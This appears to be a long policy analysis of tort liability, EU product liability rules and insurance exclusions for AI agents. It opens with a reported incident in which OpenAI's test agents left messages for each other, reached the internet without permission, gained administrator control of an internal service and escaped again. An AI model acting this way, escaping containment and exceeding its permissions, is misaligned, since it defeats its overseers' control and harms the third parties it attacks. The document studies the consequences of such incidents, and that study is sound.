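If Hugging Face sued for negligence in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously. OpenAI would have to defend the care it took, and a claimant could find plenty of evidence against the company in its technical report.

In May, agents in training runs left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. By 5 July the company had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It fixed the problems it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents began getting out again the next day, through a weakness nobody had known about.

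OpenAI could argue that it could not have foreseen this particular weakness, but that probably wouldn't help, since only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that deployers ought to know about this kind of harm from published incidents. Any firm whose agents break out of a test next year will find it even harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

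Whether OpenAI took reasonable care is more open to dispute. Delangue told Fortune (2026) that constant monitoring of agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI itself concludes that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. It turned safeguards off to measure what the models could do, but that does not obviously justify leaving the test unwatched, because a monitor can alert a person without restraining a model. Under the Learned Hand formula, an inexpensive precaution that OpenAI already owned and that would probably have caught the attack is close to ideal evidence for a claimant.

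OpenAI's best reply is that it investigated the alarms, took the compromised service offline, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A commentary in Lawfare points out that OpenAI's public disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence. On either side's account, OpenAI found out about the attack days after it ended, but the two sides differ about how. Bonta says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, while OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

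Pusateri's point that all the major labs face this problem would carry some weight in a negligence case. According to an earlier Lawfare article, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of carelessness, so a firm that did what its competitors do is in a better position. But following industry custom isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of their competitors had none either.

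In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would find it harder to recover for its kind of loss than to show that OpenAI was careless. Most of the known cost is staff time, specialists' fees and rebuilt systems, and US courts sometimes reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes widening the duty of care to cover economic injury from AI models that behave much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Hacking a company fits that description well. Ramakrishnan would also let such cases reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful, so this would remain a negligence rule, though a much stricter one.

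### The harm that remains after reasonable care

A negligence claim against OpenAI would concern alarms that staff misjudged and logs that nobody read. A competitor that assessed its alarms correctly and read its logs would owe nothing in negligence if its agents broke out anyway. That could easily happen, since researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

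In the earlier invented example, a job cost $60 and caused $70 of expected harm with autonomous AI, and cost $100 and caused $15 of expected harm with a person directing it. Suppose $10 of monitoring reduces the autonomous version's expected harm to $50. The monitoring costs less than the harm it prevents, so a court would expect it. Suppose also that both firms, and everyone who works for them, take reasonable care.

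| Invented example, per job | Monitored autonomous operation | Human-directed service |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, including monitoring | $70 | $100 |
| Expected harm that remains | $50 | $15 |
| Cost to a careful firm under negligence | $70 | $100 |
| Cost to a careful firm under strict liability | $120 | $115 |

Under negligence, neither firm pays for the remaining harm, and autonomous operation is $30 cheaper. Under strict liability, both firms pay for it, and human direction is $5 cheaper. Shavell (1980) explained the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A negligence rule can make people carry out an activity carefully, but once they do, they have no reason to do less of it. Strict liability affects both how carefully they act and how much of the activity they carry out.

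A victim could still argue, as in the bakery case, that leaving out human approval was itself careless, since approval here costs $30 more than monitored autonomy and prevents $35 of harm. But victims usually win negligence cases by pointing to a specific lapse, such as an ignored alarm. It is much harder to show that the defendant should have organised a whole line of work around people.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but someone must still be entitled to claim, willing to claim, and able to collect from a firm with enough money. If claims cover only 40 percent of the harm in the example, the autonomous job still costs the firm less than the human-directed job, at $90 against $106. Human direction would become cheaper only if victims recovered more than about 86 percent of the harm.

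Hugging Face's case shows how large this gap can be. The company is prominent and knows who attacked it, and OpenAI has admitted the main facts, yet Hugging Face has asked for computing power rather than damages. Users whose data the agents saw but did not misuse would struggle to show any loss. For harms like these, replacing negligence with strict liability would make little difference to what the developer pays.

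### Whether running AI agents is abnormally dangerous

US courts impose strict liability for a few dangerous activities, such as blasting. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for using this existing doctrine, under its older name of "ultrahazardous activities", to decide who should pay when AI models go wrong. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law courts often follow, sets two conditions for strict liability of this kind in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

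The easier the July attack was to prevent, the stronger the negligence claim and the weaker the case for strict liability, which requires that care cannot make such testing safe. Bonta's complaint presents the attack as the predictable result of bad monitoring. Delangue also blamed engineers' mistakes in a television interview, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people leave running even though it can leak or be filled with the wrong product. Security experts quoted by Fortune instead expect such events to continue because, in their view, advanced AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. A claimant seeking strict liability would need a judge to accept the experts' view.

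The agents also caused no physical harm. Copied code and stolen credentials are unlikely to count as such, although an attack on a hospital's systems could injure patients. The testing probably isn't in common usage, since few companies run thousands of agents with their safeguards off.

The common-usage condition matters most for competition between firms. Using agents to answer customers or order supplies is increasingly common, and the risk is mostly financial. A court could therefore hold OpenAI's tests abnormally dangerous and still, without contradicting itself, apply negligence to all these businesses. Strict liability would then raise the cost of developing powerful agents, with little effect on the cost of using them in place of staff.

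If courts did extend strict liability to deployers, they might apply it only to agents that act without human approval. In the example, the careful autonomous firm would then pay $120 per job, while the careful human-directed firm would stay under negligence and pay $100. Human direction would be cheaper by $20 instead of $5. It would also be cheaper in some cases where autonomy was the better choice for everyone, because only the autonomous firm would pay for accidents that happen despite its care.

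Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will go this far under current law, but he still expects negligence liability to push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security, according to Axios. Anat Lior, another law academic, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining how the AI works, for instance when a driverless car runs a red light. If judges often did so, negligence and strict liability would differ less in practice.

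Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT includes a claim that does not depend on whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The state alleges both negligence and strict liability and seeks damages (PPC Land, 2026). But the suit concerns a consumer product and its users, so a ruling for Florida would not necessarily help a third party like Hugging Face.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

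The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, extends a form of strict liability to AI by treating software as a product and making manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it.

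Article 5 of the directive gives the right to compensation to "any natural person" who suffers damage from a defective product, so a company such as Hugging Face cannot claim. Article 6 limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, add that purely economic loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under it.

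So a parent could claim if a defective AI agent erased the family's photos, but a self-employed accountant who lost client files to the same agent could not, nor could a shop that lost a week's sales. Individual users of Hugging Face would do no better than the company, because the agents copied data rather than destroying it. In addition, the model that drove most of the attack was not a product on the European market, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

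For those who can claim, the directive is stricter than negligence but does not make the manufacturer pay for every accident. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release, and they can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. In most member states, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Victims will therefore bear some of the harm that reasonable care does not prevent.

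The directive also has a limited effect on the choice between autonomous and human-directed work, because it places liability mainly on the developer. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product. Developers can pass the cost on in their prices, but unless they charge more for autonomous use, firms that have people direct the AI will pay the same increase as firms that let it run autonomously.

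A second European proposal would have helped business victims more. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position must therefore rely on its national law, which often requires proof of carelessness.

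### Weil's case for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that US courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. He considers negligence too narrow because claimants must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Sometimes nobody knows of a precaution that would have worked, and the safest choice would have been to wait.

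Strict liability alone would still not cover the worst outcomes, because a developer cannot pay damages that exceed its assets, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working courts. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where victims can still sue and the developer can still pay. These damages go beyond the victim's loss, and US courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop in these cases.

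Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million accident and a 1 in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $10,000 for the accident and $10 million for the catastrophe. If the developer will only ever pay for the accident, the court must add $1 billion to the $1 million award to make the developer bear the whole risk in advance. An insurer asked to cover such awards would closely examine how the developer ran its tests.

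This would add a legal reason to charge a firm more than the harm it has done so far, which the break-even condition lacks. It covers catastrophes that autonomous systems might cause, but not the gradual loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The July incident looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, since the direct loss was small and the same behaviour could do far more damage at a bank or a hospital. But punitive damages require a victim who sues for damages, and neither Hugging Face nor California has done so.

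The size of the award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 million, the extra $1 billion becomes $100 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. The US Constitution limits punitive awards as well. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. On that basis, a court could award about $9 million here. The Supreme Court has let judges consider harm that was likely but did not happen, which helps Weil, though probably not enough to justify a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

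### Bills that would impose strict liability

Legislatures could settle the matter before courts do. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability claims against AI developers, including a strict liability claim for unreasonably dangerous defects. But Congress has been slow to act on AI. In 2026 Axios still described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main AI-specific federal law enacted.

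A 2025 Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, was closer to Weil's approach. It would have made developers strictly liable to people harmed by an AI they were not using, if the AI's conduct would have been a wrong when done by a person. They would not have had to prove that the developer was negligent. The legislature ended its 2025 session without passing the bill.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post prompted by the incident, proposes a similar rule for anyone who deploys an AI model. Courts would treat the attack as if OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face, and would consider the AI's intent where the law requires intent. The post argues that the party best placed to prevent harm will do more to prevent it if that party must pay for all of it, while fault rules reward paperwork that makes a firm look blameless. Unlike the European directive, this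 rule would make the deployer liable, and the deployer usually decides whether to keep people in charge.

### The cost of compensating victims

The most developed argument against strict liability is that it can make the people it protects pay for insurance twice. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, accepts that carelessness may be hard to prove when AI is opaque, and that strict liability could therefore reduce accidents. But many victims are already insured. If an AI system causes an injury that leads to a $50,000 hospital bill, the victim's health insurer would normally pay it. Under strict liability, the AI company's insurer must cover the same injury, and customers pay for that second policy through higher prices while still paying their own health premiums. Geistfeld concludes that potential victims are worse off unless the gain in safety exceeds this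 extra cost.

Geistfeld's view may particularly influence judges, because Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The argument is strongest for bodily injuries in a country where most people have health insurance. It is weaker for losses that victims rarely insure, and it would not apply to a rule that charged firms without paying victims, such as a fine. The argument also leaves out any benefit other than safety. Someone who values human direction for its own sake might accept more expensive compensation in return for a rule that discourages careful firms from operating AI autonomously.

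Blycha and colleagues expect that if strict liability arrives before firms have ways to manage and insure the exposure, the scale of the risk will become an obstacle to using agents at all. That may not serve people who want to slow autonomous operation, because a rule that deters careful firms could leave the work to firms with little to lose. The effect on careful firms depends heavily on whether insurers will cover them and on what terms.

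## Insurers' exclusion of AI from ordinary business policies

Businesses that use AI usually have no insurance specifically for it. Their ordinary policies don't mention AI, so they cover an AI loss much as they would any other. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) defines it as risk that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude, and lists professional, public liability, cyber and directors' insurance among the affected lines. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, co-written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI and cited by CSIS, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced.

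Silent cover favours autonomous firms if they do more harm than human-directed ones. Insurers often base general liability premiums on a firm's sales or payroll, so a firm that replaces half its staff with an AI agent may pay the same premium or a lower one. As in the earlier example of equal premiums, the autonomous firm then keeps its whole $40 cost advantage per job, and other policyholders help pay for its accidents.

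Twenty years ago, insurers found that their standard policies were paying for hacking losses they had never priced (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI*). They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. Many are now preparing to do the same with AI losses.

### The standard exclusions

A commercial general liability (CGL) policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. Most US insurers base these policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO released three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents.

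| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. The definition doesn't mention whether a person approves the output.

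The words "arising out of" could make the exclusions very wide. Many US courts require only some causal connection to satisfy them, which is less than a victim must show to prove negligence. If a building contractor used AI only for an estimate, and that estimate contributed to a later injury, the insurer could refuse the claim, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. But courts also interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, as the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* points out, so an insurer could lose where AI played only an incidental part. No leading case has yet settled how courts will read the new forms.

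The exclusions matter less for purely financial losses, because general liability policies mostly didn't cover those. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, for example, was for the price difference between two fares. The exclusions would matter more if a chatbot gave a customer dangerous medical advice or defamed a competitor.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions in other lines of insurance. W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could trigger it. The exclusion defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This closely follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition but omits that definition's next sentence, which says that AI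 systems vary in their autonomy.

Berkley's form also excludes claims about a company's own policies and procedures on AI, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. Directors could therefore lose cover whether they let AI run unsupervised or supervise it badly, so they have no insurance reason under this form to choose one over the other.

### How far the exclusions have spread

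More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests by April. That percentage may cover only a few companies, because PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* links it to requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. According to the article, Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

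A broader review by the data company Insuraviews gives a much lower figure. Regulators had approved over 41 percent of the generative AI exclusions filed from 1 January to 21 April and rejected fewer than 1 percent, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. More than half were presumably still waiting for a decision. By either figure, regulators rarely reject these exclusions. Their reasons for doing so included vague definitions, overly broad wording and conflicts with new state AI laws.

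Approval only gives an insurer permission to use a form. Insurers often file exclusions early to keep their options open, then add them to particular customers' policies or to none. AIG obtained approval for an AI exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, which found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. Rosanes (2026) cites this count in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The records are filings rather than policies, and one filing could affect every policy that an insurer sells in a state, or none of them.

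Nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Yet in September 2026 the page title of *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI. A co-founder of Testudo, an AI insurance company, had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the losses those exclusions leave uninsured.

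Competition among insurers may slow the adoption of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Claims Journal in the same article that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive and that some insurers may charge more to cover AI instead of excluding it. She expects policyholders to have considerable influence through what they buy and negotiate at renewal. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

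### Why insurers want to withdraw

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, judged generative AI against nine criteria for insurable risks that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. CSIS relies on this assessment but describes it inconsistently. It says in one place that AI fails on loss frequency and in another that it fails on average loss, and it counts either five or six other criteria as under strain. In its summary, the Geneva Association names the three most serious problems as the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and how much less insurers know than their customers. It expects that in the medium term AI losses will become frequent enough to assess, and it calls its ratings subjective.

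Insurers have few past AI losses from which to estimate future ones. CSIS cites losses ranging from C$812 for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. This exaggerates the difficulty, because its examples include different risks that an insurer could price separately. Anthropic's settlement was over copied books, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a fraud that used an AI-generated video. But an insurer would still have only a few years of claims for each risk, from models that companies have since replaced.

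Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, cited by CSIS, the organisers warned that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collected little data on AI use. Without that data, insurers risk adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are also the keenest to buy. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses found signs of this. Firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures wanted cover more than other firms did.

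The hardest problem for insurers is that one faulty model could cause losses at many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million AI loss in a given year. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will see more than 20 claims only about once in 600 years, so $20 million would almost always be enough. If instead all the firms use the same model and either all suffer the loss or none do, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

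Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A premium that covers only the average loss would therefore be far too low to keep the insurer solvent. CSIS compares this risk with terrorism and nuclear accidents, for which governments have provided financial backstops.

Human approval would reduce the losses from shared failures, though probably not by enough. If people at the 10,000 firms caught four out of five of the model's errors before any damage was done, the insurer would still owe $2 billion. But insurers could reasonably charge firms with reviewers less, and those firms' staff might notice the fault early enough to warn others. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives another reason to distinguish autonomous agents from supervised ones, which is that their capabilities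 appear to be growing faster than their reliability and making incidents more severe.

CSIS also reproduces a table in which ordinary policies exclude AI losses in 90 of 112 combinations of loss and policy type. The table is weak evidence for CSIS's view that insurers are retreating from AI coverage, because the Geneva Association adapted it from a 2023 Aon analysis that predates the ISO exclusions. Many of the gaps also have nothing to do with AI. For example, an employment policy would not normally cover patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved.

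### Whether the exclusions penalise autonomy

Suppose two builders use generative AI to calculate the size of a roof beam. At one firm, an engineer checks the result and signs it. At the other, an AI agent makes the calculation, orders the beam and schedules the crew without human review. Each beam fails and injures someone. If both policies contain the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer can refuse both claims on the same grounds. The first builder could argue that the engineer's mistake caused the injury, but the AI's calculation would still be part of what led to it, which may be enough for the exclusion to apply.

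The ISO wording can favour an autonomous system over a human-directed one. A machine that inspects parts and rejects faulty ones without supervision might fall outside the definition because it sorts things rather than creating content, although the word "responses" is vague enough to make this arguable. A chatbot that an employee uses to draft safety instructions would clearly fall inside it. The Geneva Association considers older, narrower AI relatively insurable because it works within defined limits. The predictability of a system's output can matter more to insurers than whether a person approves it.

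The exclusions treat autonomous and human-directed use of generative AI alike, so their wording discourages use of the technology without encouraging human direction. They can still affect each firm's costs differently. Without cover, the firms in the earlier example pay for their own accidents. If victims recover in full, an autonomous job again costs $130 and a human-directed job $115. Autonomy is then $15 more expensive, whereas it was $40 cheaper under silent cover at equal premiums.

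This effect depends on the firm having enough money to pay and on victims being able to win their claims. Under a negligence rule, a careful autonomous firm might owe little for the accidents that remain, so losing its insurance would cost it less. The exclusion also hurts the human-directed firm more than average costs show, because an accident that happens once in ten years could bankrupt a small builder. Its owner may care much more about that risk than about a $15 difference per job.

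Either firm could keep its cover by giving up generative AI entirely, and this is the clearest incentive the exclusions create. Few firms seem likely to do so. Big “I” cites a Bain & Company estimate that 95 percent of US companies use generative AI.

### Exclusions aimed at agents

A few exclusions mention autonomy. Some insurers' own definitions of generative AI include autonomous agents alongside language models and image generators, according to Insuraviews. But an insurer that excludes everything on such a list treats agents no worse than chatbots. CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July 2026 it was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI. If ISO defines an agent by its ability to act without approval, insurers would have a standard form that excludes autonomous operation while leaving many human-directed services covered.

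Older policies may already exclude AI by accident. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2026) argues that existing policies assume human control. For example, coverage under cyber and technology policies often depends on what a "user" did. CSIS warns that a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent acting alone. An employee who approved the same action would be a user, so a firm that keeps people in charge would probably have a stronger claim.

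Cyber policies also usually require a security event, such as someone breaking into a system. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses. The agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. There may have been no hacker and, at the start, no unauthorised access, so the company could have no cover. Some insurers are discussing an explicit exclusion for costly decisions by agents working as designed.

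Underwriters could also distinguish between firms without changing the wording, by attaching CG 40 47 only to customers whose AI agents act alone, but most underwriters don't currently know which customers those are. Insuraviews expects insurers to start restoring cover for AI use that customers disclose and can audit. That would encourage firms to keep good records, but not necessarily to have people approve what the AI does. An agent that logs every action might pass an audit more easily than an office where employees paste text into a chatbot.

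### Cyber insurers are mostly keeping AI covered

The withdrawal is far from universal. Eight insurance executives and analysts told Reuters in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies, and that insurers were mostly clarifying how it applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* likewise calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover, unlike directors' and employment policies, where several insurers have introduced absolute exclusions.

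Cyber insurance cannot replace most of the cover that the ISO forms remove. It generally excludes bodily injury and defamation, and doesn't pay when a customer loses money by relying on an AI system's false answer, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. The largest part of a typical cyber claim is the policyholder's own lost business. Insurance for that loss has little bearing on whether the firm pays for harm it does to others.

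### Operating without insurance

CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". Its best example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload and Iran's exports fell sharply.

A builder whose policy contains the AI exclusion CG 40 47 still has a general liability policy, unlike the tanker that a port refused, which had no liability insurance. The standard certificate that US businesses show their customers lists policies and limits but usually not every exclusion. Most customers would therefore accept the builder as before, unless they asked specifically about AI.

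Many firms may not know that they have lost cover, in which case they cannot take the loss into account when deciding whether to keep people in charge. In the Geneva Association's survey, conducted before the ISO forms took effect, more than 60 percent of medium-sized and large firms believed their insurance already covered generative AI. Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover by revising definitions, so that a firm discovers the change only when it makes a claim.

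A large company that notices the exclusion can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent's risks. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks, according to CSIS, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored them. A captive spreads losses over time, but the group still pays for them, so it keeps its incentive to avoid harm. Firms can also operate underinsured, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, with far less insurance than the claims against them might require.

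A smaller deployer would find it hard to pass the cost back to the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that spends $20,000 a year on the service and owes an injured person $2 million could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. Developers often protect customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for bodily injury or discrimination.

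CSIS's claim therefore seems too strong for AI in general, though it may prove true in some trades. A hospital or a large construction client could require its suppliers to have explicit AI cover, and suppliers whose policies exclude AI would then be unable to take that work. Elsewhere, losing cover is most likely to deter a firm that has enough assets to fear a lawsuit but not enough to absorb one. Such a firm might give up AI, add human approval or carry on as before, depending partly on whether specialist insurers will sell it the missing cover, and on what terms.

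## Insurance policies written for AI agents

Specialist insurers now sell cover for AI losses that ordinary policies exclude or don't mention. If these insurers looked closely at their customers, they could charge autonomous firms more for the extra harm they do, which would help firms that keep people in charge. But insurance also lets a cautious firm hand work to an agent without risking bankruptcy.

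*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), cites surveys finding that about 60 percent of business leaders admitted slowing their use of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions, and that more than 90 percent wanted insurance tailored to AI. If those answers are sincere, the lack of insurance has been holding back autonomous operation.

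### What the policies cover

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A company that sells an AI tool can promise its customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re covers the compensation if the tool falls short.

Armilla, a Canadian start-up, arranged liability cover with insurers at Lloyd's in 2025 for companies whose AI tools harm customers or other people. According to the Financial Times, the cover depended on the tool performing worse than expected. If a chatbot answered 95 percent of questions correctly when Armilla assessed it but later answered only 85 percent correctly, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. Armilla suggested that such a policy could have covered some of Air Canada's loss in the Moffatt case if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. But a chatbot that stays at 95 percent still gets one answer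 in 20 wrong, and the firm might have to pay for those mistakes itself.

According to the website AgentCertified, AIUC's policies cover five kinds of loss: false output that costs somebody money, leaked data, infringement of intellectual property, harmful content, and faulty tool actions, such as a mistaken financial transaction. The site lists the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as the first policyholder. Cover for faulty tool actions matters most to autonomous firms, because it applies to what an agent does as well as what it tells people.

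There is some demand for AI insurance. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, reported by Insurance Business, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. Trout and colleagues describe explicit AI cover as early and inconsistent. They think insurers could offer large companies limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and testing. For now they advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. A firm with a specialist policy could therefore have no cover if a faulty model update harms it and thousands of others on the same day.

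### What AIUC-1 requires of an agent

AIUC's cover relies on AIUC-1, a private standard for the security and reliability of AI agents. AIUC describes the standard in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited for AIUC-1 check the customer's controls, while AIUC runs technical tests on the agent and issues the certificate. It repeats the tests and reassesses the customer every year.

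AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool.

1. The firm restricts the agent to approved tools and checks each request to use one.
2. It limits how often the agent can act or how much it can spend.
3. It keeps a record of every tool the agent uses.
4. A tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job.

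The example also includes human approval of sensitive actions, but only as a "supplemental control" that the firm may select. Two related parts of the standard are also optional, one providing ways for people to intervene and the other sending high-risk outputs to a person. A copy of the second part, *Flag high risk outputs* on myctrl.tools, suggests that firms define "high-risk" through criteria such as thresholds for financial advice.

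An online shop could therefore let an agent pay refunds of up to $100 without human approval and still meet the standard's requirements on tools, limits and records. AIUC-1 generally penalises autonomy only when it is badly controlled. In a copy published by the software company LatticeFlow AI, the standard calls for restricting agents to actions consistent with their "operational context and declared objectives", a restriction that software can enforce without a person.

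AIUC could distinguish between the two kinds of firm. Its response defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can choose and perform actions "without contemporaneous human approval", taking into account how reversible and consequential those actions are. It also recommends that banks reassess a system when they change its autonomy or the threshold above which a person must approve an action. Whoever reviews the system would then at least see that a bank had removed its human approvers.

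AIUC develops the standard, tests the agents and grants the certificates, so it has several interests in the outcome. It discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assessors can create "correlated false confidence". If its tests missed a dangerous weakness, every firm that passed them could have that weakness.

### Whether autonomous firms pay more

In November 2026 the insurance broker Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to change their underwriting and pricing as human safeguards lose effectiveness (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Lockton arranges insurance for its clients, so its warning is a forecast of what insurers might do, not a price any of them charges.

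The forecast might not help human-directed firms much. If agents act too fast for people to follow, insurers have a reason to charge more when nobody approves a transaction, but they also have less reason to give a discount for human approval, because an employee who approves hundreds of payments an hour may catch very few errors. In the earlier invented example, human direction reduced the expected harm of a job from $70 to $15. If hurried approval reduced it only to $50, the human-directed job would cost a fully liable firm $150, against $130 for the autonomous one.

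Insurers may soon need to settle liability questions about AI agents that buy things. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* reports that experts warn scammers could manipulate these agents into buying from fake merchants. A customer who approved each purchase might notice a suspicious seller, though people also fall for fake shops.

Earlier, in February, Lockton's reinsurance business published a report with Armilla that called for clearer classification of AI risks (Lockton Re, 2026). According to Carrier Management (2026), the report suggested treating AI as its own risk class. An insurer that made only this change would charge a firm for using AI, whether or not a person approved the results.

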